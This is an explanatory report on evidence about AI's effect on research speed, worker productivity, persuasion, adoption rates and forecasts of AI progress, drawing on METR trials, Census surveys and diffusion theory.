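AI could speed up research once and then leave it at a steady higher pace, or each improvement could make the next one come sooner. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency lets AI make research *a* times as fast, while the next doubling takes *b* times as much work. The next doubling then takes b/a times as long as the last. If the first takes six months and *b* is 1.5, two values of *a* lead to opposite outcomes:

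| Research speed-up per doubling (*a*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6 months | 5 months | 4.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | 11.7 months |

AI helps with research in both rows, but progress accelerates only in the first. Whether AI's help makes progress accelerate depends on whether that help grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and nobody has published reliable estimates of both. Evidence that agents are useful, or even that they have doubled a company's pace, is not enough to settle the question.

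Cotra argues that continued improvement will probably speed researchers up more and more. A simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads within a year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Compute for experiments could become the limit if agents produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. In her own model, when compute is fixed, a 12-fold increase in labour already produces only a 3.5-fold increase in discovery.

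Self-accelerating progress would make capability scores curve upwards over time. nostalgebraist sees two roughly straight lines with a sudden change in slope between them, which looks more like a one-time improvement in methods. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would favour self-accelerating progress. Either pattern could be noise, because there is only one year of data since the change and only a few internal models.

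METR's account of how the work is done is also consistent with both. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and AI mostly assists. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but staff described early signs that it soon might. If it does, the value of *a* could rise, because agents would no longer have to wait for people to choose the next experiment.

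Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Figures for yearly efficiency gains and the compute spent on experiments would best help distinguish between the explanations, but he defended withholding exactly what drives the speed-up because it could show competitors how to go faster.

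## Experiments with people and how quickly their results age

Anthropic's researchers guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but nobody had checked this by having half of them work without the models. In a randomised trial, experimenters assign people or tasks at random to be with or without a model, then compare the results. In trials run in 2025 and 2026, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, laboratory novices did about equally well with and without it, and AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. Each result applies to the models used in that trial, and better ones were usually available by the time the result was published.

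### What a trial can show

If programmers who use AI finish sooner than those who don't, AI may be the reason, or faster programmers may have adopted it first. Random assignment separates these explanations because it gives both groups a similar mix of fast and slow workers and of easy and hard tasks. Statisticians can calculate how much imbalance is likely to remain by chance.

Experimenters also need an outcome that AI cannot inflate, which rules out the amount of code. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study in which code output rose 30% with no significant gain in completed software. METR instead had programmers define their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and compared the times:

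change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A result of −50% means that tasks took half as long. At +19%, a one-hour task takes 71 minutes.

### Sixteen programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing reported bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

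The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Nearly everyone expected AI to save time:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
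| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The result's uncertainty interval runs from +2% to +39%, so a slowdown is likely but its size is not well known. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own predictions of difficulty.

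Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. AI could have sped up someone new to a small project. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but that task had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

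Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up developers in the same setting. Their trial was good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 did not help every skilled programmer, but it did not test the models of 2026.

### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for distrusting them. AI changed task time by an estimated −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones.

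At face value, the estimates imply that a task taking one hour without AI took 71 minutes with it in the first trial, but 49 minutes for the returning developers. However, both new intervals include zero, and the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration", a firmer conclusion than these intervals alone justify. METR based its view partly on conversations with the developers and on how they had chosen their tasks.

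Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. AI saves 26% of the time over all ten tasks, but if the developer withholds the two that AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%.

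Some developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more of them unwilling to work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and could not say how long each had taken. Most of these problems will get worse as models improve, because developers will lose more by giving up AI for half their work.

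One solution is to compare two models instead of comparing a model with nothing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

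Nobody in this design has to work without AI, and participants cannot withhold tasks. However, a speed-up of 1.8 over Opus 4.6 does not show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Researchers could compare each new model with the last and multiply the ratios, but the result would still be relative to Opus 4.6. The task is also easy to score, and models have improved fastest on that kind of work. METR published the pilot on 30 November, three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

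### How large the gains feel

Surveys don't require taking AI away from people, but they depend on people guessing how they would have worked without it. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

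Both answers can be honest. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of a month on her main project, where AI does not help, and 20% on charts and small tools, which AI helps her make ten times faster. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 months, so she is nearly three times as fast. But her work may be no more valuable than before if the charts matter little and she would otherwise have spent that time on the main project.

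A threefold speed-up means taking 67% less time. The returning developers in METR's second trial took 18% less, a speed-up of 1.2, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval is a speed-up of only 1.6. The trial probably underestimated the gain, and several features of the survey could have inflated its estimate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

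METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have known about the first trial and corrected for it, or corrected too much, or had work that suits AI less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR discounted the Anthropic polls partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

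The survey also asked about March 2025, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable that month. The first METR trial was under way then, and its developers were taking longer with AI. The survey had different participants and asked a different question, but its median answer was more favourable than the trial's result, as were the developers' own estimates, which were about 40 percentage points too favourable.

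### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners learn laboratory skills, including some that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on practical tasks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to both LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet.

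The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people did so in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without. The groups differed by only one success, which is no evidence that the models did harm. The result is also weak evidence that they did not help, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

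Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with LLMs were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but gains much larger than that look unlikely.

Novices gained far more when they worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A model can supply much of a written answer but cannot practise a manual technique for someone. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also find it harder than experts to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right question.

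People in the LLM group became less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

### Persuasion by text

The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave a much clearer result. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

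In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did. Champion debaters fell 6 points short of AI, even with cash prizes and time to prepare. After coaching that let them practise against the AI and study their own conversations, the gap was still 4.1 points. When the researchers restricted AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it lost 4.2 points of its advantage and roughly tied with the coached debaters. A fourth experiment offered people a £1 bonus they could give to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

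The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 37 to 74 would add only as much as going from about 18 to 37. People can also read only a limited amount in a quarter of an hour. Later models might therefore gain less from writing more, at least in this kind of conversation.

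The participants' changes of mind mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid, and all the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a doorstep canvasser or a friend.

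### How far the models had moved

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how dated each trial was. The values below are the highest scores known at each date, based on the records above and Epoch AI's score for o1. Some may be slightly low, because the leading company can beat its own record before another company overtakes it.

| Trial | Models released | Trial ran | Published | Frontier ECI, start to publication | Rise from start to November 2026 |
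|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first developer trial | June 2024 to February 2025 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 143 to 147 | 31 points |
| METR, second developer trial | Latest tools, mostly 2025 | From August 2025 | February 2026 | 150 to 155 | 24 points |
| Hong and colleagues, biology | Up to August 2025 | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | 147 to 155 | 27 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion | May 2024 to early 2026 | October 2025 to May 2026 | June 2026 | 150 to 163 | 24 points |

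Faster publication would help only a little. METR published its first trial within weeks of finishing, but some of the developers had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on the index, and the best model by then scored 147. Models can also change during a trial. The LLM group in the biology trial received GPT-5 after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so its results combine several generations of models. Using the same models throughout would have made the comparison cleaner, but the results would have been even more out of date.

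Greater precision takes time too. METR's first trial took about five months to cover 246 tasks and produced an interval 37 points wide. Precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the interval would take nearly 1,000 tasks. At the same rate, the 16 developers would need about 20 months. The frontier would rise 23 points in that time if it kept the pace seen since 2024. Recruiting more developers would shorten the wait, but it would also make it harder for METR to find enough people willing to work without AI, which is already a problem.

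A finding that AI does not help people goes out of date fastest, because any later model can overturn it. This applies to the 19% slowdown and to the biology trial, whose authors warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable. A finding that AI beats people is less likely to be overturned, because models improve much faster than debaters do. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates in which Llama 3.1 405B, a model from July 2024, won 51.2% of the time against experienced debaters. That near parity is out of date for models as a whole, although judging a formal debate is different from measuring whether people changed their minds. The lead over people that Hackenburg and colleagues measured could still shrink if developers train models to refuse persuasion tasks or if people learn to ignore long messages.

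The gap between felt and measured speed has a better chance of lasting, because its likely cause does not depend on the model. A programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. But only METR's first trial has compared felt and measured speed for the same people doing the same work, and it had 16 participants. The 40-point gap may not hold elsewhere, and people may sometimes underestimate how much AI helps. The biology novices who used LLMs lost confidence in them over eight weeks, perhaps because they could see their experiments fail.

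## How fast people and firms have taken up the models

Surveys and companies' own counts cover far more people than controlled trials, which include a few dozen to a few thousand, but they show less about how those people benefit from the models. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to nearly a billion in July 2026, and about a fifth of American firms now report using AI. In software, where the evidence is best, the amount of code has risen far more than the number of finished products.

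### From a new method to a changed economy

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four things that people often call "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change laws. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so.

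Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, from a World Bank talk, illustrate a slightly different division with examples from software. The last column lists the evidence that bears most directly on each stage:

| Stage | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | LLMs | Benchmark scores, time horizons |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with people |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Counts of users, hours and firms |
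| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Productivity statistics, changes in how firms work |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion sets the pace of social change because a model has no effect on society until people use it. Suppose a hospital needs five years to test a model, connect it to its records and retrain its staff. If a laboratory starts releasing better models every two months instead of every four, the hospital still needs about five years.

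Their best evidence comes from decisions with serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were ones doctors had already found.

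Elsewhere, the obstacles to adoption are more ordinary. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a model cannot learn it from documents. Agents are also unreliable in a way that accuracy scores don't show, as Narayanan explained in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail 30% of the time on any task, so somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

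### What the critics changed

The blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. He objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed such self-improvement. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory, so a better technical design cannot remove them. Narayanan later gave the example of medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, however quickly a computer proposes the drug.

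In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself. Narayanan made this caveat part of the main claim in his 2026 keynote, saying that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and giving self-improvement as his example. He still thinks that adaptation takes decades, and he thinks it has not really started even in software engineering.

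The theory's defenders are more honest for allowing this exception, but it makes the theory harder to test, because they could attribute any sudden change to a discontinuity. Their narrower predictions are more useful for testing it. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI outperformed professional fundraisers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which counts somewhat against this prediction, though giving away part of £1 is a small sacrifice.

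Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast, which they had first attributed to a cognitive bias. In the 1990s, people got used to the internet gradually while they waited for computers to become affordable. A new AI feature can reach everyone on the day of its release, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion, but only slightly.

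### A billion weekly users

OpenAI's occasional announcements provide the longest series of usage figures. The first two counts in the table come from Willison (2024), a software developer's blog, and those for March and August 2025 come from Willison (2025). The others come from Search Engine Land, WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

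| Date | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion |

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 11 million a month up to August 2024, by more than 40 million a month over the next 14 months, and by about 20 million a month after October 2025. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025. Growth in one product's users must eventually slow because the number of people with internet access is limited, and some new AI users will have chosen Gemini or Claude instead.

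People who consider the spread of AI unprecedented often cite ChatGPT's early growth. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading. Instagram is of little use until a person's friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. People can also try a tool out of curiosity within two months, but that is too little time for it to change how they work.

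They add that growth slowed sharply once the curious had tried ChatGPT, with users only doubling over the following year. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the early 100 million was an estimate of monthly users and the later counts are weekly. The slowdown was also temporary. Weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 500 million seven months later, and had passed 700 million by September 2025, when they made the argument.

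Their stronger objection is that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The most capable models had improved a great deal in that year, mostly because of reasoning, but hardly any ChatGPT users were using them. Use of reasoning models rose when GPT-5 began to select a suitable model automatically. A weekly count of users also gives equal weight to a person who asks for one recipe and a person who works with the model all day. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a large study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports a shift from work towards personal matters.

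### One question, two answers

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no. In November the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

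| Period | Wording | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 7% |
| October 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17% |
| December 2025 to early May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Any business function | Just over 21% |

The winter and spring range is from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The trade publication TechInformed reports the last figure from a working paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis.

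If the change of wording is ignored, adoption appears to have tripled in five quarters, doubling every nine to ten months. If the new wording would have raised the early-2025 figure by the same factor of 1.7, that figure would have been about 12%, and the doubling time would be about 18 months. That is fairly close to the doubling time under the old wording alone. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption grew 68% in the year to September 2025, which is a doubling every 16 months.

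Even the new wording may miss many firms that use AI. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Five times as many European firms report some use as report use in production. If the same ratio held in America, the 7% of early 2025 would correspond to about 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found with its new question months later. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that a list helps people remember what they use better than a single general question does. The European ratio may also not apply to American firms.

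Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI a few months ahead. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Late that year, the expected share was over 20%, and the actual share was later 21%. Over six months, firms' plans predict adoption better than an extrapolated doubling time does.

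### Why users, hours and firms give different speeds

Around the end of 2025, the share of American business that used AI was anywhere between a sixth and nearly a half, depending on the unit:

| What the surveyor counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |

The second figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the third from a survey of individuals that Allen cites. Weighting by employees raises the share because firms that use AI are larger than average. If 18% of firms employ 32% of workers, those firms have about twice as many employees on average as the others. The 32% includes everyone at those firms, including those who don't use AI, and leaves out people who use AI at firms that reported none.

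Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports a still higher figure, based on payments: 46.6% of businesses in the company's spending data pay for AI. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, and its customers may be more interested in new software than the average business. Its data would also miss firms whose employees all use free accounts.

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American households for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) and found that about 40% of working-age adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The personal computer had reached 20% three years after its first mass-market model, and the internet had reached 20% after two years. But most people used generative AI infrequently, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimated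 gain in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made each assisted hour 25% more productive.

The number of users and the hours of use can also grow at different rates. If 40 of 100 employees use a model for one hour of a 40-hour week, it assists 1% of the group's working time. If the same 40 people use it for eight hours a week a year later, that figure rises to 8%, although the number of users hasn't changed. User counts are a good measure of a technology's early spread but a poor measure of its later growth, so the slower growth of ChatGPT's weekly users since October 2025 doesn't mean that AI use as a whole has slowed.

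Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison with the personal computer also depends on the measure. They found that people adopted generative AI faster overall, but only about as fast at work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, whereas chatbots are free to try, and suggest that generative AI may have spread much more slowly if we account for how intensively people use it. They may be right, but they don't say how many hours people spent at their computers in the early 1980s, which we would need to know to make that comparison.

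### Eight times the code, 30% more releases

Software engineers adopted agents early and leave detailed public records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* studied 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It found that agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use (described in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*).

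They explain the difference by dividing software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for faults. Agents speed up mainly the writing. If writing takes a share s of the work and becomes eight times as fast, total output rises by this factor:

1 / (1 − s + s/8)

An increase of 30% corresponds to coding taking up about 26% of developers' time. That is plausible, since studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put the figure between 9% and 61%. At 26%, even instant coding would raise output by only 36%.

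Developers throw away much of the code their agents write, so eight times as many lines does not mean they produce useful code eight times as fast. In SWE-chat, a dataset of conversations between open-source developers and their agents, developers kept only 44% of the agents' code in the versions they saved. Those developers had volunteered to have their sessions logged, so they may not be typical. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because a release may contain anything from a spelling fix to a year's work.

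Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that better models will not remove the limits on deciding and delivering. The GitHub study cannot establish this because it measured the agents of its time, and agents that could dependably test and maintain software would also shorten the delivery stage. The prediction rests more on accountability. A bank that loses its customers' money through a software fault has to answer for it, so it will want employees who understand the code. It could still need far fewer of them, or need them to read the code much less closely.

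Some gains in activity produce nothing of value even when the work is good. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute draft documents twice as fast and use the time saved to file twice as many, the court decides no sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor see this pattern in law and in scientific research, where people compete for a limited number of victories or publications.

### The dynamo and the forty years

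Economists faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when offices were filling with computers but productivity growth stayed low. Paul David, an economic historian, answered it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) with the history of electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's stations opened.

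A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The gains came once each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. This change required new buildings, new training and more independence for workers, and firms worked it out mostly by trial and error.

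Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to go through the same process with AI. An office that uses an LLM to write the same weekly report faster is like the factory that kept its shafts. The office might gain more by dropping the report and letting managers ask an agent about the data, but then someone has to decide who is responsible for the answers.

The comparison is weaker as a forecast of how long this will take, because the 40 years combine two delays. The first was the time needed to build power stations, lay cables and replace steam engines that still worked, and the second was the time needed to learn how to organise an electric factory. LLMs largely avoid the first delay, since people can use them over existing networks on phones and computers they already own. Their makers need new data centres, but users don't have to wait for one to be built nearby. Learning how to organise work around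 LLMs could still take decades. David's figures can't separate the two delays, because factories were buying motors and learning to use them at the same time.

Models also change faster than motors did. A factory owner who rebuilt around electric motors in 1910 could rely on them to work much the same way in 1920. A firm that reorganised in 2024 around chatbots that needed a person to check each step might have had to start again in 2026, when agents could work for hours. This could delay adaptation, since waiting for the next model may be wiser than rebuilding around the current one. But better models could speed it up by doing some of the rebuilding, such as connecting old databases to new software.

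### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business can make it look less productive before it looks more productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), trace this to investments that the usual statistics do not count, such as new procedures and training. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign the work for a year, so output falls to 90 units a day and measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but the statistics do not count it as output. If the firm then makes 120 units a day with all 100 employees, measured productivity is 20% above where it started, and some of that gain is a return on the uncounted redesign work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, forming the J in the paper's title.

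When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American statistics for such investments related to computer hardware and software, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measures indicated.

The J-curve could explain why heavy use of LLMs might coexist with small measured gains, but the same dip would appear if firms were wasting their money, because a redesign that leads nowhere also takes people away from production. Comparing firms would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the J-curve explanation is right, the firms that reorganised first should be the first to become more productive. Few firms had agents to reorganise around before 2025, so even the earliest have had less than two years to show gains.

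## How forecasts have moved and how they have scored

AI forecasters have only a few years of data to extrapolate from, so small choices about how to treat those data can shift a predicted date by years. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, pushed back its predicted date for fully automated coding by three to five years. By November 2026 its members expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Experts have often underestimated the test scores that models went on to achieve, but the group's fast scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress overall than occurred.

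### Two growth rates from one set of results

METR's results of January 2026 gave two doubling times for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days in a fit to models since 2019, and every 88.6 days in a fit to models since 2024. After t days, a quantity with doubling time T has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). The last column below starts from the 320 minutes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 and assumes 2,000 working hours a year:

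| Models in the fit | Doublings in three years | Growth in three years | Horizon in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 5.6 | 48-fold | About six working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 12.4 | 5,300-fold | About 14 working years |

The two rows differ only in the window fitted. METR used the same tasks and scoring for both. The forecasts differ by a factor of five after one year and by a factor of 110 after three years.

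METR had already faced this choice of window in its original 2025 report, which gave a doubling time of seven months. METR also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate.

The forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on the window. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" about 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Two values are too few to determine which curve is right. A straight line through them reaches 100% in February 2028. On an S-shaped curve, the ratio of research Claude led to research it didn't, which rose about 35-fold in those six months, would rise 35-fold again in the next six, and Claude would lead 92% by February 2027. Todd's extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, falls in between, with nearly full automation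 plausible by the end of 2027.

### What the age of the era can tell

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993). He assumed that an observer has no special position in time, so the present is equally likely to be any moment in the thing's life. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of that life is over, which means the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the present age (97.5/2.5 = 39).

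If the LLM era began with ChatGPT, it is four years old, and the 95% range for how much longer it will last is about five weeks to 156 years, with a median of four years. If it began with the transformer, the range is three months to 370 years.

Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall. He saw it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and by the same reasoning it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

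The present is probably not a random moment in the LLM era. People ask how long an era will last mostly when it is new or when they expect it to end. Gott warned against using his rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see the marriage begin. If most people who apply the rule to LLMs do so early in the era, the rule will usually underestimate how long the era has left.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected more broadly that the rule ignores everything else people know. Under it, a 14-year-old dog would have an even chance of reaching 28. Caves offered to bet Gott that a group of old dogs would not live to twice their ages, and Gott declined. People know less about how long technological eras last than about how long dogs live, but they know something about chip supply, investment and research, and any of that should count for more than the era's age.

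Gott's reasoning can also apply to a trend. The chance that something aged a years lasts at least another y years is a/(a + y). In January 2026 the fast trend in time horizons was two years old, so its chance of lasting at least three more was 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. That estimate may be too high, because analysts chose the trend's starting date after noticing that growth had sped up. A trend chosen for its steepness is more likely than a random one to be steep partly by chance.

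### Different events under one name

Forecasts of AGI range from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because forecasters are dating different events.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
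| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

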